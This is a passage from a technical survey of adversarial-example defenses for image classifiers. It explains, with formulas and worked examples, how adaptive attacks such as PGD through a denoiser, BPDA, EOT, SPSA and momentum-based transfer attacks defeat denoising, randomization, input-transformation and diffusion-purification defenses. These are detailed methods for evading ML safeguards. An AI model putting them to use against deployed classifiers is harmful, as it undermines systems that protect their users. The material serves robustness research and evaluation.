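Here f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed while the denoiser is trained. Liao and colleagues tried two choices of layer and a third variant that uses the classifier's ordinary loss instead.

| Variant | What training minimizes | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
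| Feature-guided | Difference in the last convolutional layer | No |
| Logits-guided | Difference in the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities | No |
| Class-label-guided | Classification loss on the cleaned image | Yes |

The logits-guided denoiser removed part of the attacker's perturbation and added changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. It did not restore the original photograph, and its output had more pixel error than the adversarial input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later cleaning networks, which rarely recover the original image and more often smooth the perturbation.

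### Training and reported accuracy

For the tests in their paper, Liao and colleagues altered each of 30,000 ImageNet training images with seven attacks, producing 210,000 adversarial images. The attacks were FGSM and its iterative version with two, four or eight steps, computed on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet, separately or together. Perturbation budgets ranged from 1/255 to 16/255.

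Training the denoiser took fewer than 30 passes through these images, far less work than ensemble adversarial training. But the comparison is uneven because the denoiser relied on a pretrained classifier.

The contest version used 15,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. The team altered them with 14 attacks, all with a perturbation size of 16/255 and most of them iterative and aimed at several networks at once. It trained a separate feature-guided denoiser for each of four classifiers: an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, both with ensemble adversarial training, a 152-layer ResNet, and a 101-layer ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet. The entry averaged the four classifiers' logits and chose the class with the highest average.

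The table gives the paper's accuracies on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. All rows except the ensemble-trained network use an ordinary Inception v3 as the classifier. "White-box" is the paper's label.

| Defense | Clean | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
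| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

At 16/255, the logits-guided denoiser raised accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2% in the "white-box" test and lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a point. The denoiser trained for Inception v3 also worked in front of a ResNet, where accuracy at 16/255 was 71.7%, almost as high as with a denoiser trained for that ResNet (72.9%). When Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser on 750 classes and tested it on the other 250, accuracy was 65.7%. The denoiser had evidently learned something general about the perturbations, but the test attacks were still FGSM and its iterative version.

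### What the "white-box" attacker knew

Liao and colleagues computed the "white-box" images with two attacks, FGSM on Inception v3 and a four-step iterative attack on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and the 50-layer ResNet together. The attacker therefore knew the classifier's weights but not that a denoiser processed the images first. No gradient passed through the denoiser, although its design would have allowed this. The same two attacks had also produced part of the denoiser's training data.

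This was a transfer attack by the usual definition, since the images were computed on the bare classifier and then tested on the denoiser and classifier together. The ensemble-trained network was also tested on images computed on other networks, so its 58.0% is not a white-box result either.

A footnote in the paper concedes that these attacks should be called oblivious, a term from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). An oblivious attacker targets the unprotected network, unaware of any defense. Carlini and Wagner used this attacker as a first check that any defense should easily pass. They studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them with attacks that took the detector into account.

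The footnote is accurate, but the abstract still claims greater robustness to white-box attacks. A reader who missed the footnote would think the 69.2% result was much stronger than it was.

### PGD through both networks

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the code and trained weights that Liao's group had released. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks with randomly chosen classes succeeded every time. Liao and colleagues had reported accuracy between 73.7% and 75.8% at the same budget, depending on the variant.

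The attack needed no special technique because the denoiser is differentiable and involves no randomness. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,\hat{x},y) = \Big(I-\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} L(\theta,\hat{x},y), \qquad \hat{x}=x-D(x)$$

The factor on the right is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. The bracket, in which I is the identity matrix, describes how a small change to the input alters the cleaned image. An oblivious attacker leaves out the bracket and computes the classifier's gradient at the uncleaned image, so its step may do little harm after cleaning. Standard software computes the full product automatically. Training the denoiser already required sending gradients back through the classifier and into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the calculation to the input pixels.

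Athalye and Carlini broke a second defense, pixel deflection, in the same note, but for that attack they had to approximate a step that has no useful gradient.

They also rejected the oblivious attacker as a standard for judging defenses. Carlini had helped define it only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent, and many earlier defenses already resisted it. A serious attacker would at least consider that a defense might be present. Even without the denoiser's weights, such an attacker could train a similar denoiser and attack that.

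This weakness was already known. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained autoencoders to clean adversarial MNIST digits. For one small network, cleaning cut the error on these digits from 99.9% to 2.3%. But fooling the autoencoder and network together took an average distortion of only 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the network alone, so the autoencoder made the system easier to attack for anyone who knew about it. Liao and colleagues cited this work and noted that it covered only MNIST.

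Later researchers tried cleaning images with diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps. These are harder to attack because they are random and their gradients take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a full-gradient attack on a shortened, nine-step version that cut accuracy to 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD. The attack ran for two days on two high-end graphics cards, each processing 16 images per day, so the result comes from only about 64 images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness. According to *FlowPure* (2025), none of the cleaning methods it compared was practical against an attacker with gradient access to the whole system.

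### What the contest win showed

The contest's attackers were oblivious too. The denoiser's average accuracy of 95.3% therefore shows that it could undo most perturbations that other teams had computed on classifiers available in 2017. This was an achievement because the teams had built their attacks independently. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues wrote that image cleaning fails against attackers who know about it but can be effective against those without access, and they gave the winning entry as their example.

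Winning the competition did not show whether the defended system had fewer adversarial examples or just different ones. Adding a denoiser changes which perturbations cause errors, so an attack designed for the classifier alone may fail even if every image still has harmful perturbations close to it. The white-box results show that such perturbations still existed with the denoiser in place.

The protection against transfer attacks also weakened with time. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, computed attacks on four ordinary networks and tested them on 1,000 images from the contest. At 16/255, FGSM fooled the denoiser defense on 4.9% of the images, while their best attack fooled it on 82.6%. They designed the method with such defenses in mind, but they didn't need access to the denoiser to compute the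 images. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the denoiser.

### SPSA, an attack without gradients

Uesato and colleagues had broken the denoiser two months before Athalye and Carlini, also by running PGD through both networks. The Uesato paper is better known for SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a gradient-free attack for non-differentiable defenses. SPSA adapts an optimization method from 1992.

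SPSA tries to lower the margin J, the network's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the image. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw n random vectors v, each with one entry of +1 or −1 for every pixel value.
2. For each vector, change the image slightly along v and in the opposite direction, and measure the margin both times.
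3. Turn each pair of measurements into a rough estimate of the gradient, and average the estimates.
4. Move the image in the direction that lowers the margin, then bring it back within the perturbation budget.

The estimate from one vector, with a small step δ, is

$$g_i = \frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Suppose an image has two pixel values and the true gradient is (3, 1). The vector (+1, +1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, 4). The vector (+1, −1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 1). With hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the errors are far larger, and canceling them takes many more vectors.

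Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA with batches of 8,192 for up to 100 iterations, which can require more than 800,000 evaluations of the network per image, although many attacks finished in under ten iterations. Smaller batches can make a network look robust when it is not. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, SPSA reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 29% accuracy using batches of 256 and to 0% using batches of 8,192.

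They tested three ImageNet defenses on 1,000 random images with a perturbation limit of 2/255, choosing an attack suited to each defense. The middle column gives accuracy under the kind of attack each defense's designers had used.

| Defense | Designers' kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | About 1% (gradients sampled over the random choices) |
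| Guided denoiser | 75% | 0% (PGD through both networks) |

JPEG compression rounds values, which leaves no useful gradient, but SPSA needs only the defended model's scores on slightly different images, with compression included. Gradient-based attacks broke the other two defenses. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its measured risk under that attack and its true worst-case risk. The denoiser had the largest gap in their study, 75 percentage points, although it was the easiest of the three defenses to differentiate.

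SPSA can also help check whether a network's apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, which had 47% accuracy under a gradient attack at 8/255. The network's accuracy under SPSA was 51%, and for only 0.2% of the images did SPSA succeed where PGD failed. They called this far from conclusive, but it suggests that gradient masking did not cause PGD to miss many adversarial examples.

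## Random resizing, JPEG and other image transformations

The guided denoiser failed because attackers could compute gradients through it. Three other ImageNet defenses from the same period were meant to prevent this by altering the image at random, using operations without a useful gradient, or both. In 2018, researchers found general ways around both techniques and reduced the accuracy of all three defenses to 0%.

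### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an existing classifier. For Inception v3, the first step resizes the image to a random side length s between 299 and 330 pixels. The second places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros. An image of side s fits into the frame in (332 − s)² positions, so the number of possible outcomes is

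$$\sum_{s=299}^{330}(332-s)^2 = 12{,}528$$

The defense needs no training and reduces accuracy only slightly. Inception v3 still recognized 97.3% of the clean images that it had classified correctly without the randomization. The defense relies on iterative attacks transferring poorly. If an attack uses many small steps to fit a perturbation closely to one network, moving the image by a few pixels may be enough to make the attack fail.

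Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. One did not know about the random steps, another computed the attack for one fixed placement of the image, and the strongest computed it for 21 fixed placements at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception v3. The last column covers 500 images and the others cover 5,000. The network classified all of these images correctly before the attack.

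| Attack | Unaware of the defense | One placement | 21 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack iteratively search for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than using up a fixed budget. They therefore tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push the image back. This helps explain the high accuracies in the last two rows.

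The strongest attacker would account for all 12,528 outcomes, but Xie and colleagues dismissed this as "computationally impossible" and thought the search might not converge. A version of the defense built on the ensemble-trained network came second in the NIPS 2017 competition.

### Cropping, rounding, JPEG, total variance and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations in front of a ResNet-50.

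| Transformation | What it does | Random | Useful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Averages predictions over 30 enlarged crops of 90 by 90 pixels | Yes | Yes |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds each pixel value to one of 8 levels | No | No |
| JPEG compression | Rounds the strengths of the patterns that make up each small block | No | No |
| Total variance minimization | Drops about half the pixel values and rebuilds a smooth image from the rest | Yes | No |
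| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs | Yes | No |

Total variance minimization looks for the simplest image z that agrees with the pixel values it kept:

$$\min_{z}\; \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(z)=\sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{i}\|z_{i,:,k}-z_{i-1,:,k}\|_2+\sum_{j}\|z_{:,j,k}-z_{:,j-1,k}\|_2\Big]$$

The mask M is 1 for values the defense keeps and 0 for those it drops, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term keeps z close to the input at the kept values. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighboring rows and columns in each color channel k, so it increases when z reproduces a fine, grainy perturbation. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03.

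Quilting uses a million 5-by-5-pixel patches collected from the training images. The defense replaces each part of the input with a similar patch, which in most tests it chose at random from the ten closest. The output therefore contains only pixels that the attacker never touched, but the attacker can still influence which patches the defense selects.

Attack size here is the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 76% accuracy on clean images, classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly with cropping and 30% to 40% with total variance minimization or quilting. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal, and quilting then withstood 80% to 90% of attacks computed on the original network, even at a size of nearly 0.08. When the attacker had the retrained network's weights, accuracy at a size of 0.06 was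 between 31% and 50% for cropping, total variance minimization and quilting.

None of these attackers took the transformation into account. Guo and colleagues called an attacker who knows the network but not the transformation "gray-box". This is the same as the oblivious attacker in the denoiser tests. Yet they had criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They left attacks designed to get around the transformations to future work.

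### Pixel deflection

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) defended classifiers by overwriting a random pixel with another chosen at random from a small surrounding window, and repeating this 100 times. This changes only about one pixel in a thousand, and classifiers still recognize clean images after 1,000 replacements.

The replacements fall mostly on the background, because attacks alter the whole image while classifiers respond mainly to the object. To find the object, the defense uses activation maps, which show how strongly each region supports a class. An attack usually changes the top class but leaves the true class among the top few, so Prakash and colleagues took a weighted average of the maps for the five most likely classes, giving each class half the weight of the one ranked above it.

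The defense then removes noise with a wavelet transform, which describes the image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and orientations. It shrinks the coefficient c of each pattern by a threshold T:

$$Q(c)=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,\,|c|-T)$$

With a threshold of 5, for example, a coefficient of 12 becomes 7 and one of −3 becomes 0, so the faint patterns disappear while the strong ones remain.

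The tests used ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly. With a majority vote over ten runs, the defended network had 98.9% accuracy on clean images, 81.5% under FGSM, 83.7% under iterative FGSM and 98.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attackers knew the classifier's weights but ignored the defense. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD because they believed it did not scale to large images.

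### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

The single-step network of 2016 had learned to mask its gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the way someone designed the defense. They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defense makes random choices.
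- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defense runs a network many times in a row.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, including random resizing and the image transformations of Guo et al., which were the only two tested on ImageNet. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

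The warning signs of masked gradients given earlier also apply to these defenses. Two examples are a single-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one and a transfer attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues also list an attack whose success rate does not rise with a larger perturbation budget.

Some of these signs were visible in the original papers. With random resizing, accuracy was 32.8% under one step of FGSM but 62.9% and 81.3% under the two iterative attacks. The attacks had different limits, so the comparison is imperfect, but it should have prompted a test with an iterative attack that used the full budget. Guo and colleagues reported as a strength that accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew larger. Thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defense, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial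 training, it had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images computed on another network.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

To attack defenses with shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the model, and a backward pass, which works out how each pixel affected the loss. BPDA uses the real transformation g in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function h in the backward pass:

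$$\nabla_x L(\theta,g(x),y)\;\approx\;\Big(\frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}, \qquad h(x)\approx g(x)$$

Most cleaning steps return an image close to the one they receive, so the identity function, h(x) = x, often works. The first factor then drops out:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,g(x),y)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This is the classifier's own gradient, computed at the transformed image. An oblivious attacker would compute it at the untransformed image instead.

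A defense might round pixel values to the nearest multiple of ten. A tiny change to a value of 123 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD cannot change the pixel. In the hypothetical example below, BPDA gives gradients for three pixel values, the attacker takes three steps of size 1, and the classifier's loss is linear for simplicity.

| Pixel value | Rounded | BPDA gradient | After three steps | Rounded | Rise in loss |
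|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 120 | +0.03 | 126 | 130 | 0.30 |
| 147 | 150 | −0.02 | 144 | 140 | 0.20 |
| 130 | 130 | +0.05 | 133 | 130 | 0 |

After the first step, the values are 124, 146 and 131. All three still round to the same numbers as before, so the loss has not changed. The attacker keeps going because BPDA still gives a direction to step in. By the third step, two of the values round to different numbers, and the loss has risen by 0.50. Without the rounding, the same three steps would have raised it by only 0.30.

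Rounding blocks some changes to pixel values and enlarges others. Suppose values are rounded to the nearest multiple of 10, and a pixel's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds. A shift of 3 then has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold, which changes the rounded value by 10. The average change is 3, the same as without rounding, so the identity function is a good substitute for rounding over many pixels.

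BPDA has to use the real transformation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes against two CIFAR-10 defenses, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

### Expectation over transformation

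Random defenses require a different technique. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, or EOT, to make adversarial examples that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes. Instead of raising the loss for one version of the image, the attacker raises the average loss over all the transformations t that might occur. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of k random draws is enough to estimate it:

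$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,t_i(x),y)$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is positive in 70% of the draws and negative in 30%, always with the same magnitude. A single draw then has the wrong sign 30% of the time, and the average of nine draws has the wrong sign about 10% of the time. The attacker makes new draws at every step, so the remaining errors tend to cancel over the attack.

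An attack using EOT does not need to consider all 12,528 outcomes of random resizing. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a CIFAR-10 defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. They concluded that the attack in the original test of random resizing, which used 21 placements, had failed because it overfit to them. EOT avoids this by making new random draws at each step.

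### Accuracy under the new attacks

Athalye and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 defended by random resizing or by Guo's transformations, using 1,000 random ImageNet images and a random target class for each. They used EOT alone against random resizing and against cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG. They combined EOT and BPDA against total variance minimization and quilting, because both defenses are random and non-differentiable. Athalye and Carlini used PGD with BPDA against pixel deflection.

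| Defense | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy | Perturbation limit in the new attack | Success at hitting the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | 0.031, or about 8/255 | 100% |
| Guo's strongest transformation | Over 60% | 0% | 0.01 (relative Euclidean size) | 100% |
| Pixel deflection | 81.5% to 98.0% | 0% | 4/255 | 97% |

The new attack on random resizing had a smaller budget than the 10/255 allowed in the FGSM attack behind the 32.8% figure. The criterion for success was also stricter. Because the defense is random, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. For pixel deflection, they counted an attack as successful if the classifier chose the target class in nine runs out of ten.

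Athalye and colleagues limited their attack on Guo's transformations to the smallest perturbation in the original tests. They give this limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. The smaller number fits better, because if a typical pixel value is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative size of 0.01 comes to 0.005, or a little more than 1/255.

Uesato's group used different methods and got almost the same results for JPEG and random resizing, with perturbations limited to only 2/255. Two teams therefore broke these defenses within months of their publication.

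### Whether secret randomness protects

The designers of these defenses argued that an attacker cannot prepare for a choice the defender has not yet made. Xie and colleagues pointed out that the placement of the image is not set in advance, even within the defended model. Guo and colleagues argued that the attacker must find one perturbation that works for the whole range of the transformation's possible outputs, which is harder than fooling a classifier on a single image. They considered randomness "particularly crucial" to a strong defense.

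They were right that the task is harder, but EOT showed that it is still feasible. The attack on random resizing used only the rule that generates the defender's random draws, not the draws themselves, and the resulting images fooled the classifier in ten out of ten runs. Athalye and colleagues also rejected the argument that the extra computation protects the classifier, writing that a defense is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

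Randomness can help an attacker who can retry. If an adversarial image fools a random defense on 10% of the draws, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Resending a failed image to a fixed defense always gives the same result. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends that designers avoid randomness whenever possible, partly for this reason and partly because randomness makes defenses harder to test.

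To be useful, a classifier defended by random transformations has to give the same answer for a clean photograph whichever transformation is applied, and Guo and colleagues retrained their networks to achieve this. But the less a classifier reacts to the random change, the less that change can disrupt an attack.

Keeping a defense's design secret may protect more than keeping its random draws secret. Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works. They still think a convincing test should let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that cropping and rescaling failed again under adaptive attacks, as did two other random defenses.

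### Larger collections of random transformations

In 2019 Edward Raff and others combined many weak transformations into a defense called Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). For each image, BaRT randomly chooses which transformations to apply, their order and their settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and color changes among the transformations. Raff's group tested BaRT on ImageNet against an attack that combined EOT and BPDA, and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses.

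The test used the right techniques, but its BPDA substitutes imitated the transformations poorly. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Like Raff's group, they trained a small network to imitate each transformation. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther.

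They attacked the rebuilt defense with 40 steps of PGD and EOT at 16/255, and varied only the backward pass:

| Backward pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Small trained networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

The trained substitutes did worse than the identity function, which requires no training. More than half of BaRT's apparent accuracy under attack was due to the attack's inaccurate gradients.

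Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defense of this type. They used only differentiable transformations so that they could test it properly, and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. The tuned defense kept 70.8% accuracy under a standard EOT attack at 16/255, and 85.5% under AutoAttack with EOT. An attack with a better loss function and optimizer for noisy gradients cut accuracy to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. They did not run the full 1,000-class task, but defending is normally harder with more classes.

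### Purification with diffusion models

The most successful later defense of this kind cleans images with a diffusion model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, call their method DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise η:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x^{adv}+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{I})$$

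The time t*, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh randomness each time, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.15. With a common noise schedule, the added noise then has a standard deviation of nearly 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, far larger than a perturbation of 4.

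They proved that the noisy versions of clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as t* grows. But the noise also destroys the content of the photograph, so they had to choose an intermediate value. The theorem applies to whole collections of images, and it does not guarantee that the classifier will label any particular purified image correctly or that an attacker who knows the method will fail.

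An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs gradients through the whole cleaning process. Storing every step takes too much memory, so the evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the one that cleans the image. Under AutoAttack with 20 EOT draws and a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 40.9% accuracy on 512 ImageNet images, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison.

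Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint gradients used to attack DiffPure were too inaccurate. They used a shorter purification process in the backward pass, so that they could compute gradients through it directly, and ran PGD with EOT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with the new ones. BPDA was weaker than both, leaving accuracy at 81.5%. An attack that treats purification as the identity in the backward pass can fail simply because many steps of adding and removing noise are far from the identity.

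On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.7% for DiffPure at 4/255, about the same as the 39.1% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their own variant, which purifies each image eight times with different amounts of noise, reached 42.2%. These figures are probably too high because the ImageNet attack used 20 steps of PGD, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

Researchers have kept finding stronger attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) presents an attack on diffusion purification and attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) reports that the adaptive tests of DiffPure were still insufficient. It also found that one way of running purification keeps nearly the same robustness with fewer steps, which reduces computation but also makes full gradients easier to compute.

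## Transfer attacks built against adversarially trained models

Ensemble adversarial training was meant to protect only against attackers without access to the model, and at first it seemed to work. In the original tests, no transfer attack raised the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet's error above 27%. By 2019, attackers could fool the same network on up to 90% of images using gradients from undefended networks.

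### Why extra steps hurt transfer

An iterative attack does more damage than FGSM to the network it is computed on, but usually less to other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* measured this on 1,000 ImageNet images that every tested network classified correctly. The table gives the share of images misclassified after attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3, with perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The last two columns are for networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, an Inception v3 (ens3) and an Inception-ResNet v2.

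| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | ens3 | Inception-ResNet (ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% | 7.8% |

As the basic iterative method took more steps, its success on other networks gradually fell. The paper compares this to overfitting in ordinary training, because the attacker optimizes an adversarial example on the source network and then tests it on another. Networks trained on the same images have similar class boundaries around an image, but each also has small regions of error that the others lack. An attack that always follows the latest gradient easily ends up in one of these regions.

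The comparison also suggested remedies. Better optimization methods and more varied data help a network generalize, so they might help an adversarial example transfer.

### Momentum

The first remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big\}$$

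The total starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and transfer was best near μ = 1, which keeps all of it. The size of the gradient varies a lot between steps, so the attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values to give every step equal weight.

Here are two steps on an invented image with three pixel values, using μ = 1 and α = 1.6. The last two columns show the total change to each value after both steps.

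| Pixel value | First gradient | Normalized | Second gradient | Normalized | Running total | Change with momentum | Change without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.060 | +0.6 | −0.004 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| B | −0.030 | −0.3 | −0.010 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| C | +0.010 | +0.1 | −0.006 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The second gradient for A is weakly negative, so the plain attack reverses its first step, while the momentum attack continues in the same direction. For C, the second gradient outweighs the first after normalization, so both attacks reverse. Without normalization, C's total would be 0.010 − 0.006, which is still positive, and the momentum attack would have continued upward.

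Successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it, which may help the attack get past the pockets. A simpler explanation is that fewer pixel values return to where they started, so the whole perturbation is longer, and longer perturbations may transfer better. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

Momentum alone was not enough against the ensemble-trained networks. The best single source fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet on only 15.7% of the images.

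### Attacks on several networks at once

An image that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. The Tsinghua team that developed MI-FGSM averaged the logits (the class scores) of K source networks:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\ell_k(x),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

The attack then treats the average as the output of one large network. Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. With momentum and three ordinary networks as sources, the attack fooled a fourth, Inception v3, on 87.9% of the images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. In the NIPS 2017 competition, FatFingers chose to average losses rather than probabilities for its targeted attack, according to Kurakin and colleagues. The team argued that averaging probabilities combines the networks' outputs inside the logarithm,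 which makes the loss hard to optimize.

The Tsinghua team attacked each ensemble-trained network using six other networks as sources, two of them also ensemble-trained. With momentum, the attack fooled ens3 on 37.6% of the images, ens4 (a second ensemble-trained Inception v3) on 40.3% and the Inception-ResNet on 23.3%. Without momentum, the rates were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%.

### Random changes during the attack

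Sangxia Huang's entry in the 2017 contest averaged gradients over k networks and over n distorted copies of the image for each:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{t}+\alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(\theta_j,\,T_{ij}(x^{t}),\,\hat{y}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

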